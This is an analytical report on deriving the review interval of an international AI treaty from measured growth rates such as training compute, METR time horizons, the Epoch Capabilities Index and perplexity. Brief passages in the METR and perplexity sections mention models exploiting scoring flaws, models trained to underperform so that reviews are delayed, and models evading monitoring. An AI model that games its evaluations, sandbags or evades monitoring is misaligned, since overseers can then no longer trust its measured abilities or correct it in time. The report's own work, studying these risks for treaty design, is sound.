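# Deriving an AI treaty review interval from measured capability growth rates

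## Treaty review clauses and the case for tying them to measured AI progress

Many treaties contain a review clause, which requires the parties to meet again by a stated date and assess whether the treaty is still working. The parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention hold these conferences every five years. People who draft treaties on advanced AI must also choose a date, and so far they have relied on precedent and judgment. They could instead calculate the date from measured rates of AI progress, so that faster progress would lead to an earlier meeting. Researchers already measure how quickly the computing power used for new models grows, for instance, and how quickly the length of the tasks that models can finish increases.

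### What a review session is for

Here, a *review session* is a scheduled meeting at which the parties can change the treaty's rules or thresholds. The *review interval*, T, is the time between one review session and the next.

A review session does not in itself change a treaty, but the parties may use it to make two kinds of change. Amending the main text is a formal legal act that usually needs the consent of most or all parties. Updating a *technical annex*, the part of a treaty that holds thresholds and definitions, is easier, and the parties often leave it to a smaller body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out in the notes to its draft agreement that the NPT has never been amended. The NPT's parties have instead adapted it through consensus agreements at conferences held every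 five years. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler procedure for technical changes alongside its amendment procedure.

If the parties met only when someone saw a need, somebody would have to ask for the meeting, and a state that profits from an outdated rule would have every reason to delay it. This is the main reason to set the review date years ahead. The date is also easier to agree on at signature, when nobody knows whom the outdated rule will favour. But a fixed date has drawbacks. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that expires on a fixed day unless the parties vote to extend it. He finds the arrangement simple, easy to verify and well precedented, but AI developers who expect no renewal can prepare to surge when the limits lapse, and anyone who wants to sway the vote knows when to apply pressure. A review date carries the same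 risks in a milder form, since the old rules stay in force if the session fails.

### The specimen: a conference every three years

The online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations used in training) and set up an international agency to enforce the limit. Its writers say that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses. The draft is still a useful example because it specifies who may change what, and when.

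The treaty provides for review and revision at three speeds. The slowest process, in *Article XIV*, is a conference held three years after the treaty enters into force, and every three years after that, to review whether the treaty is achieving its purposes. The parties also meet in regular session at least once a year, when they may revise the annexes if the agency's 15-member Executive Council recommends it. The agency's technical secretariat can act fastest. It may change definitions, methods and the training threshold with the approval of a majority of the Executive Council. In an emergency, the head of the secretariat can put a new threshold into force immediately, for thirty days, before the Council has voted.

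A third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and every party must accept it. If the Council recommends the amendment, a party that doesn't respond within 90 days is counted as accepting it. The three-year conference cannot bypass these requirements. It counts as a review session only because all the states whose consent an amendment needs are invited and the treaty's performance is on the agenda.

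### Doubling time, and what three years can hold

The *doubling time*, D, is the time a measured quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Suppose that an AI system can complete tasks that take a human expert one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. It will reach two hours after six months, four after a year, and sixteen after two years. In general, a quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) over a time t.

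If the doubling time D is 3.6 months, the measured quantity would double ten times in the three years between conferences, growing about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024). This report later examines the source of the 3.6-month figure and whether that rate will last. Over those three years, one-hour tasks would become tasks of roughly half a working year. At the same rate, growth would be about tenfold between annual sessions and about a hundred thousandfold between conferences on the NPT's five-year schedule. These results depend heavily on D. With a doubling time of twelve months, the quantity would grow only eightfold in three years, and a three-year interval would look far less odd.

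This draft is meant to stop the growth that such a figure measures. If the ban worked, the *frontier* (the most capable AI systems existing at a given date, whether or not anyone has released them) would nearly stand still, and a doubling time measured before the treaty would overstate the change that the next conference had to deal with. Some progress would probably continue. Finke notes that a cap on training compute leaves room for better data and algorithms, and Scher and colleagues, whose draft also restricts research, still expect some progress that nobody can effectively stop. D should therefore be the doubling time that holds under the treaty. The present rate is a fair first guess for an agreement that supervises AI development without halting it, but is closer to a worst case for a ban.

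### What other drafts provide

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours an international halt. Their draft of November 2025 resembles the specimen and keeps its three-year conference, but gives fewer parties control. The Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and amends the agreement by consensus between them; other parties may only recommend amendments. A technical body can change definitions unless the Council vetoes the change. In their notes, Scher and colleagues cite the five-yearly conferences on nuclear and biological weapons as precedents and explain that they chose three years because AI is prone to rapid shifts. They add that the period "may need to be further shortened", but do not say by how much or on what evidence.

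Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with no fixed review date. Any model trained with more than a set amount of compute would need audits, and development would pause if the auditors found the risk unacceptable. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the compute threshold. Revisions could be quick because they would not need a diplomatic conference. But the treaty would not require the institutes to review the threshold by any particular day, or the governments to reconsider whether a compute threshold is still the right kind of rule.

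Other proposals set short intervals. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, because they expect dangerous systems to need less and less compute as algorithms improve. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who argue for revising compute thresholds in regulation generally as often as every couple of months. Published suggestions thus run from about two months to three years. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a two-month interval allows growth by a factor of about 1.5 between reviews, and a three-year interval allows growth by a factor of about 1,000. These are very different policies, which is a good reason to want a method for choosing the interval.

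### The argument in premises

The case for tying the interval to growth can be set out like this:

1. Negotiators fit a treaty's rules to the AI systems they know when they write them.
2. Those systems go on changing afterwards, at a rate that researchers can measure.
3. A rule stops working properly once the systems have changed by more than a certain amount.
4. The parties cannot count on replacing such a rule in time unless a date obliges them to meet.
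5. So the interval should be short enough that the systems do not change by more than that amount before the parties meet again, and it should shrink when growth speeds up.

The first premise is the safest. Scher and colleagues chose their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with the models of 2025 in mind. Several near-frontier models that year were only slightly above the limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which they put at about four times the limit. They also warn that a model trained at the limit some years from now could be much more capable than one trained at it today.

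The claim that AI capabilities are changing fast has broad support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts capabilities that improve significantly from month to month with major legislation, which typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Tying treaty reviews to that change also requires it to be measurable, which is a stronger claim. A growth rate is useful here only if it measures something the rules depend on and lasts long enough to plan by.

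Growth alone does not make a rule obsolete. A speed limit, for example, can remain suitable after engines improve. The argument therefore needs a third premise, which people tend to skip. It sets a *tolerance factor*, F, the largest multiple by which the measured quantity may grow before the parties must replace rules based on older data. The parties must choose F themselves, because it cannot be derived from a growth rate. They can then use D to calculate how soon growth will reach that limit. They will reach it sooner than the review interval alone suggests, because the data are already old when the session opens and the new rules take time to come into force. The sum of these two delays is the *lag*, L.

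The specimen's own design weakens the fourth premise. If the secretariat can move the training threshold within a day, a thousandfold change between conferences may do the threshold little harm. This objection narrows the argument but doesn't defeat it, because the secretariat can change a number but not the purpose of an article. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trend in which developers improve a model's performance by spending more compute when the model is in use, and not only in training. If that trend went far enough, the limit on training would target the wrong thing, and a new limit on use would plausibly require an amendment, which is the slowest procedure in the drafts.

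No published work appears to derive an AI treaty's review interval from measured capability growth rates, although three works come close. The calculations in the following sections are therefore new, but they rest on published data and theory.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a pause between two rival countries can last. Both countries stop advancing their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to get ahead. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch the leader; two years in, it would need 5.74. Because this leaves the other side less time to notice and respond, deterring cheating requires more intensive monitoring, which at month 18.9 costs more than the two countries gain by cooperating. If compute doubles every three months instead,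 this happens at month 10.9. Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative, and he calculates how long an agreement survives, not how often to revise it. Still, his worked example gives a reason to think that a treaty's timetable depends on a growth rate. The relationship may not be proportional, since halving the doubling time in the model shortens the agreement's life by about two fifths rather than half.

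Finke bases the notice period for withdrawing from a treaty on a measured technical speed. He asks how much warning the remaining parties need if a state outside the treaty starts to catch up, and recommends four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Both MIRI's draft and the specimen specify twelve months. This report considers using Finke's method to set the review interval, which nobody has done yet.

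The third work, *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026), contains a formula for how often a company should recheck the legal rules it has on file. The interval is inversely proportional to the product of four factors: how fast a rule changes, how important the changes are, how much else depends on the rule, and how uncertain its meaning is. A small constant is added to the product so that the interval never becomes infinite. The formula has the right form for a treaty review interval, although the paper has nothing to do with treaties. However, each institution has to tune the scale against its own record of missed updates and wasted reviews, and a new treaty would have no such record.

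Three objections could still weaken or defeat the argument. First, review sessions take money and diplomatic attention, and each one is also an opportunity to weaken the rules. Second, forecasts are unreliable. A doubling time measures past growth, so a treaty schedule based on one depends on the trend continuing. Third, progress may come in *jumps*, advances much larger than the recent trend predicted for that date. An interval calculated from smooth growth could then leave the parties waiting for the next session just when they need to meet.

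### Where the talks stand in late 2026

Official diplomacy is at a much earlier stage than any of these drafts. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". They also agreed on a channel to communicate about AI-related incidents. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the steps important. On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Its declared subject is an exchange of views on risks and benefits,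 not a limit on training runs.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies already have a problem with their review date. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create them, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that governments can bring a resolution on AI at any time but have only one chance to review both bodies, and perhaps strengthen them, in 2027 or 2028.

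## Choosing which growth to measure

The parties must choose a measure of growth before they can calculate a review interval from it. The serious candidates are computing power, METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. These measures can give very different results for the same years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A treaty body that measured only perplexity would have seen little reason to meet during that period.

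### Computing power

The specimen treaty caps a model's *training compute*, the total FLOP used to train it. A developer can calculate this by multiplying the number of chips by their full speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% of full speed. That is roughly thirty times the treaty's limit, which the run would pass on the third day.

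Two other measures apply to a country or to the whole world. *Installed compute* is the capacity of all the AI chips in operation, and *newly added compute* is the capacity that comes into service in a given year. A change in the pace of growth shows up first in newly added compute. Suppose a country starts with 100 units and adds 100 in each of the next two years. Its installed compute doubles in the first year and grows by half in the second, but its newly added compute doesn't grow.

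Developers know their own training figures but publish few of them, so research groups such as Epoch AI estimate them from outside. These estimates can be badly wrong. In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). These included models that advanced the frontier.

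A count of operations also leaves out how well developers use them. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a large change in how developers use compute. For years they scaled up *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. After GPT-4 they made little progress in scaling it further and turned to *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A treaty's definition of training compute therefore has to say which stages it includes. If it covers only new operations, a developer can restart the count from zero by building on an existing model, or split one large run into several smaller ones and combine the results. Installed compute is harder to hide because inspectors can count chips. But it measures only what a country could do, since the same chips can train a new model or serve the users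 of an old one.

### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It defines a system's *time horizon* as the length of task, in human expert working time, that the system is predicted to complete with a stated success rate, usually 50%. This length describes the task's difficulty, and an AI system that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would.

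Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They calculated it as follows:

1. They assembled about 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a second or so, such as picking out which of four files probably holds a password. The longest took around 30 hours.
2. They timed skilled professionals on the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without a usable timing, they estimated the length themselves.
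3. They had each AI system attempt each task about eight times and marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. Partial progress usually counted as a fail.
4. For each system, they fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
5. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in the fourth step is a logistic function:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

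Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the fit gave a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. On this curve, each halving of the task length about doubles the odds of success, from even odds at an hour to two to one at half an hour and four to one (80%) at a quarter of an hour.

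Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The 50% and 80% horizons differed by a factor of four or five, but their doubling times were almost identical, at 212 and 213 days. This is useful for a treaty because the review interval depends on the doubling time, not on the length of the horizon. In one check, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. If all the human timings were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

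Errors that vary with task length are more serious. Kwa and colleagues repeated their measurement on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems with its own time estimates, and found a doubling time of around 70 days for recent models. Their own tasks gave 104 days for models from 2024. They think the SWE-bench annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which made weaker models look worse and later progress look faster. A treaty body that relied on those estimates would have scheduled its sessions about a third closer together.

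The measure has known gaps. Unlike most jobs, its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each additional sign lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. The average task had about three signs, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. But the rate of improvement was similar on messier and cleaner tasks, so the doubling time may also apply to messier work, where the horizon itself would be much shorter. A forum post, *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, objects that METR's longer tasks also demand more specialist knowledge, so the horizon reflects expertise as well as endurance.

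Some systems are also now too capable for the test to measure reliably. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR doesn't promise to test every notable model, and it publishes results only for public models, while the frontier that matters for a treaty includes unreleased ones.

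METR keeps most of its test tasks private because a developer could raise its score by training a model on them. Models sometimes exploit flaws in the scoring without prompting from their developers, so reviewers at METR check suspicious runs by hand. Under a treaty, developers would often be tempted to lower their scores instead. A developer that wanted a later review could submit a model it had trained to underperform.

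### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues, according to a set of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. No test is useful for both an old model and a new one, because either the old model fails everything or the new one passes everything. But models from neighbouring years share tests, and the index uses these overlaps to place all the models on one scale.

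Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b (not a doubling time), and the slope α_b describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α_b is 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the published scores.

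Doubling a score on Epoch AI's capability index has no fixed meaning. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later rescaled the index so that the same model scored 150. "Twice GPT-5" would be 5.4 on the old scale and 300 on the new one, and there's no reason to think these represent the same level of capability. The scale's zero is a convention, as in Celsius, where 20° is not twice as hot as 10°. The parties could still use the index by replacing the tolerance factor with a tolerated rise in points. If they accepted a rise of 10 points and the index were rising by 15 points a year, it would reach the limit in eight months.

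The index measures only the capabilities its benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the index as one of four metrics and reports a clear acceleration since reasoning models appeared in 2024. But it cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Developers can also train for the tests in the index, and whoever picks those tests can influence the result even if the models stay the same. A treaty that used the index would need a rule about who may add or remove a benchmark.

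### Perplexity, and the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To calculate perplexity, testers take a text that the model has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. They average the natural logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign, which gives the *loss*. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

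Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text, so progress in prediction should explain much of the progress in AI. He published OpenAI's scores going back to GPT-3.5, which had a log-perplexity of about 0.99. The test text was OpenAI's internal source code (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026).

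Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a policy based on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest perplexity as the measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

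Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) describes these drawbacks in detail.

Kaplan gives three drawbacks of a limit on loss. First, loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, a developer could easily avoid the limit by changing its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining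 would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

The first drawback is the most damaging for a review interval. It explains why perplexity stayed nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 despite capability growth. The second drawback probably matters less for a review interval than for a limit, because a bad score on a review measure only delays a meeting, while a bad score on a capped measure lets a developer go on building.

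Another weakness is that scores from different companies may not be comparable, because developers divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. Even OpenAI's own series may not be consistent, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also admits that it tests on a small amount of text.

Perplexity has no useful doubling time either. Lower scores are better, but they can't fall forever, because some of any text is unpredictable even to an ideal reader. Nobody knows exactly where that floor is, or therefore what share of the possible improvement remains. How scores relate to ability is just as unclear. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

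### If no measure has equal steps

Operations and hours have a true zero, so a doubling of compute or time horizon has a definite meaning. Lewis argues that this helps less than it seems to, because people who ask how fast AI is improving want to know about capability, and task length in hours is only related to capability. A statement such as "progress has doubled in speed" can be true only if each step on the scale stands for the same amount of improvement, and Lewis finds no measure of AI capability with that property.

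He compares it with judging footballers. A stopwatch measures running speed well, and faster players tend to be better, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. With benchmarks, even the measurement scale depends on a modelling choice. The spacing of scores on Epoch AI's index comes from the logistic curve in its formula, which the index assumes has the same shape for every test. Other curves fit the data about as well and would space the models differently.

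Measured in hours of time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than all previous progress in AI combined. Lewis thinks that the rising curve of time horizons and the nearly straight line of the index show the same progress on different scales. METR's data also suggest that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty, since success rates drop abruptly between tasks that take people under a minute and longer ones.

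I think Lewis is right about the scales, but a treaty calendar can survive the objection better than most claims about AI progress can.

Expressing the same measure on a different scale changes both the doubling time D and the tolerance factor F, but the review date stays the same. Suppose time horizons double every six months, and the parties decide that their rules will fail once systems can do 16-hour tasks instead of 4-hour ones. The tolerance factor is 4, which is two doublings, or twelve months. If the parties measure the square root of the hours instead, the doubling time is twelve months and the tolerance factor is 2, which also gives twelve months.

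The objection does apply to the choice of F. A fourfold increase from 4 hours to 16 may be harmless even if one from one week to four weeks is not. At each session, the parties should therefore state their tolerance as a new level that systems must not reach before the next session. A permanent rule such as "review after every two doublings" would assume equal steps, which Lewis says don't exist.

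The parties can set a review date even with a measure that only ranks systems. They can name a reference system, the most capable one that existed when they wrote the rules, and record how long it takes for a model trained within the treaty's cap to outrank it. If that took 14 months for one reference system and 11 months for the next, they have an estimate of the pace in months, without assuming anything about the size of the capability gap between ranks. Counting places in the ranking would not work because, as Lewis points out, a company can release one large improvement or divide it into a hundred small ones, and the small releases would look like a burst of progress.

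### Matching the measure to the obligation

The right measure depends on what the treaty requires, because different rules become outdated for different reasons. The clearest case is a cap on training compute, which becomes less strict as algorithms become more efficient. Growth in available compute doesn't have this effect, because the cap already limits how much can be used. Suppose efficiency triples every year, so that a given result needs a third of the compute it needed a year earlier. After three years, the specimen's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models that would have needed 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much compute at signature, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To stay equally strict, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

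Tripling is an assumption here, and the true rate at the cap may differ from the rate at the frontier, because a technique that helps the largest runs may do little for small ones. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that efficiency matters a great deal, since Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with runs below 10²⁶ FLOP. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a comment from a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

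Other obligations call for other measures:

| Obligation | What makes it outdated | Growth to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Developers get more from the same compute | Fall in the compute needed for a fixed result |
| Duty to test every model above a compute threshold | More models cross the threshold than inspectors can test | Training compute per run |
| Inspection of data centres | New sites open faster than inspectors can cover them | Newly added compute, then installed compute |
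| Safeguards for systems that can work unaided | Systems complete longer tasks than the safeguards allow for | Time horizon |
| Limit on perplexity | Later training stages add capability | Rise in a capability index at fixed perplexity |

A treaty with several of these obligations will have several doubling times, and its review interval can be no longer than the rule that becomes outdated soonest allows.

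### How a treaty changes its own measure

The choice of measure also affects how much a pre-treaty doubling time will mislead the parties once the treaty slows AI down. The parties should not time reviews by a quantity that the treaty itself limits. In the extreme case, a treaty caps training compute and ties the review date to the growth of training compute. If everyone complies, the largest permitted run stops growing, the doubling time becomes infinite, and the formula postpones the next review forever. Meanwhile, training keeps getting more efficient, so developers can train more capable models under the same cap.

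The effect is smaller with a better measure, but still large. Suppose compute per run quadruples each year and efficiency triples. Effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, then grows twelvefold a year, doubling every 3.3 months. If a cap stopped the growth in compute per run, effective compute would still triple each year, doubling every 7.6 months. With a review interval based on the earlier rate, the parties would meet more than twice as often as the remaining growth requires.

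Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides a rare measurement of the capability growth that might remain under a limit. Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download and that had the same perplexity but different release dates. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held under a treaty, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. If the rise in score that the treaty tolerates took 12 months before the treaty, it would take about 23 months afterwards, or 16 to 34 months across the confidence interval.

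Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. It may also not hold under a treaty, because developers under a limit on pretraining would move money and staff into whatever remained legal, which could speed up progress at fixed perplexity. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) relays a related warning from Anthropic that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

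The treaty may also change what outsiders can see. Anthropic's published curves include three models it had not released, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above the best one on sale. If a treaty made release more burdensome or more closely supervised, developers would probably keep more models internal. Measures that cover only public models would then show a slowdown even if the most capable models were still improving at the same rate. Inspectors would need to test unreleased models to tell whether growth had actually slowed.

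The parties must base the first review interval on pre-treaty data. If they meet too early as a result, that is safer than meeting too late, and by then they should have measurements taken under the treaty and can recalculate the interval.

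## Estimating the growth rate and judging how long it will hold

METR and other research groups already estimate growth rates for existing models, in much the same way:

1. Pick the frontier models, usually the ones that set a record on the chosen measure when they came out.
2. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of their scores and divide 1 by its slope. In logarithms to base 2, a rise of 1 is a doubling, so a slope of 0.25 doublings a month gives a doubling time of four months.
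3. Attach an error range. METR redraws its tasks and the models' attempts at random many times and looks at how much the answer varies.
4. Repeat the fit with other start dates.

METR's January 2026 estimates are enough to try this by hand. Four models set records in 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February (60 minutes), o3 in April (121 minutes), GPT-5 in August (214 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 in November (320 minutes). The line through these four points rises by about 0.25 doublings a month, so D is 4.0 months. Leaving out Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves the start date by only seven weeks but raises D to 5.2 months. Real estimates use more models, but they are also sensitive to the start date, which is why the last step matters.

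### How METR's estimate moved

METR put the doubling time at about 7 months in March 2025, 4.3 months in January 2026 and 3.6 months in November 2026. It changed both its tasks and its start date over that period, so the shorter doubling times may not reflect only faster growth. In January, METR published enough detail to separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the new start date. It had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

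| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (range 162–223) | 196 days (older models keep their original scores) |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the original tasks alone, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 as the start date moves later, so the speed-up is real. The enlarged task set also shortens the doubling time, for mostly the same models. The January headline figure of 131 days is 65 days shorter than the long-run figure of 196. About 30 of those days come from the later start date and about 35 from the new tasks.

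The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the estimates for some older models and raised them for some newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and regards the new set as better overall. Each time a treaty body replaced its tests, it would have to run the old models on the new tasks, or it could mistake the effect of the new tests for a change in the growth rate. METR did this for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. A treaty could require developers to keep retired models available for testing.

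The November figure comes from an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added tasks far longer than those in the earlier sets. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the 3.6-month figure, citing the news site The Information, along with a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra.

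A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. That is shorter than January's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023, though within that estimate's error range, and longer than January's estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. The tasks have also changed again. So the figure is weak evidence that progress accelerated further in 2026, but much better evidence that the fast pace that began around 2024 has continued.

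Separate estimates for each year avoid overlapping windows. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. These figures also suggest acceleration, but each year's estimate relies on only a handful of record-setting models.

Some of that acceleration may come from how the time-horizon scale measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed the easy stretch between 2023,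 when GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour. A window that starts in 2023 or 2024 includes this stretch and may overstate future growth. The four-model example above starts at an hour, beyond the easy stretch, and still gives a doubling time of four to five months.

### Compute and the capability index

Computing power grows more slowly than task length. Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI computing capacity doubles about every 7 months, while the capacity added each quarter doubles about every 9 months. These rates cannot both last, because installed capacity is the sum of the additions. Suppose the world has 100 units now and adds 35 this quarter, which matches the 7-month rate. If additions then grow at the 9-month rate, the next three quarters add 44, 55 and 69 units. By the fourth quarter, installed capacity is growing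 at a rate that would double it in 8 months, and the doubling time keeps rising towards 9 months. Inspectors who extrapolated the 7-month rate for a year would prepare for 328 units when there were about 302.

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, 5 points above the previous record. At the earlier rate, a 5-point gain would have taken a little over four months. One model is not enough to establish a new rate, but it suggests that 14 points a year may already be out of date.

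### When models outgrow the test

A test can measure a model's ability accurately only if it includes tasks that the model usually fails. METR's enlarged set had few such tasks left for the newest models. By the end of February 2026, a month after the set's release, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, relying on estimates for the other 26.

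As a result, the error range is very wide for the most capable models. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its results in May 2026, the range ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower, or 2.7 doublings, which is almost ten months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. A treaty body with only this measurement could not tell whether the frontier had just passed a 10-hour limit or had passed it long before.

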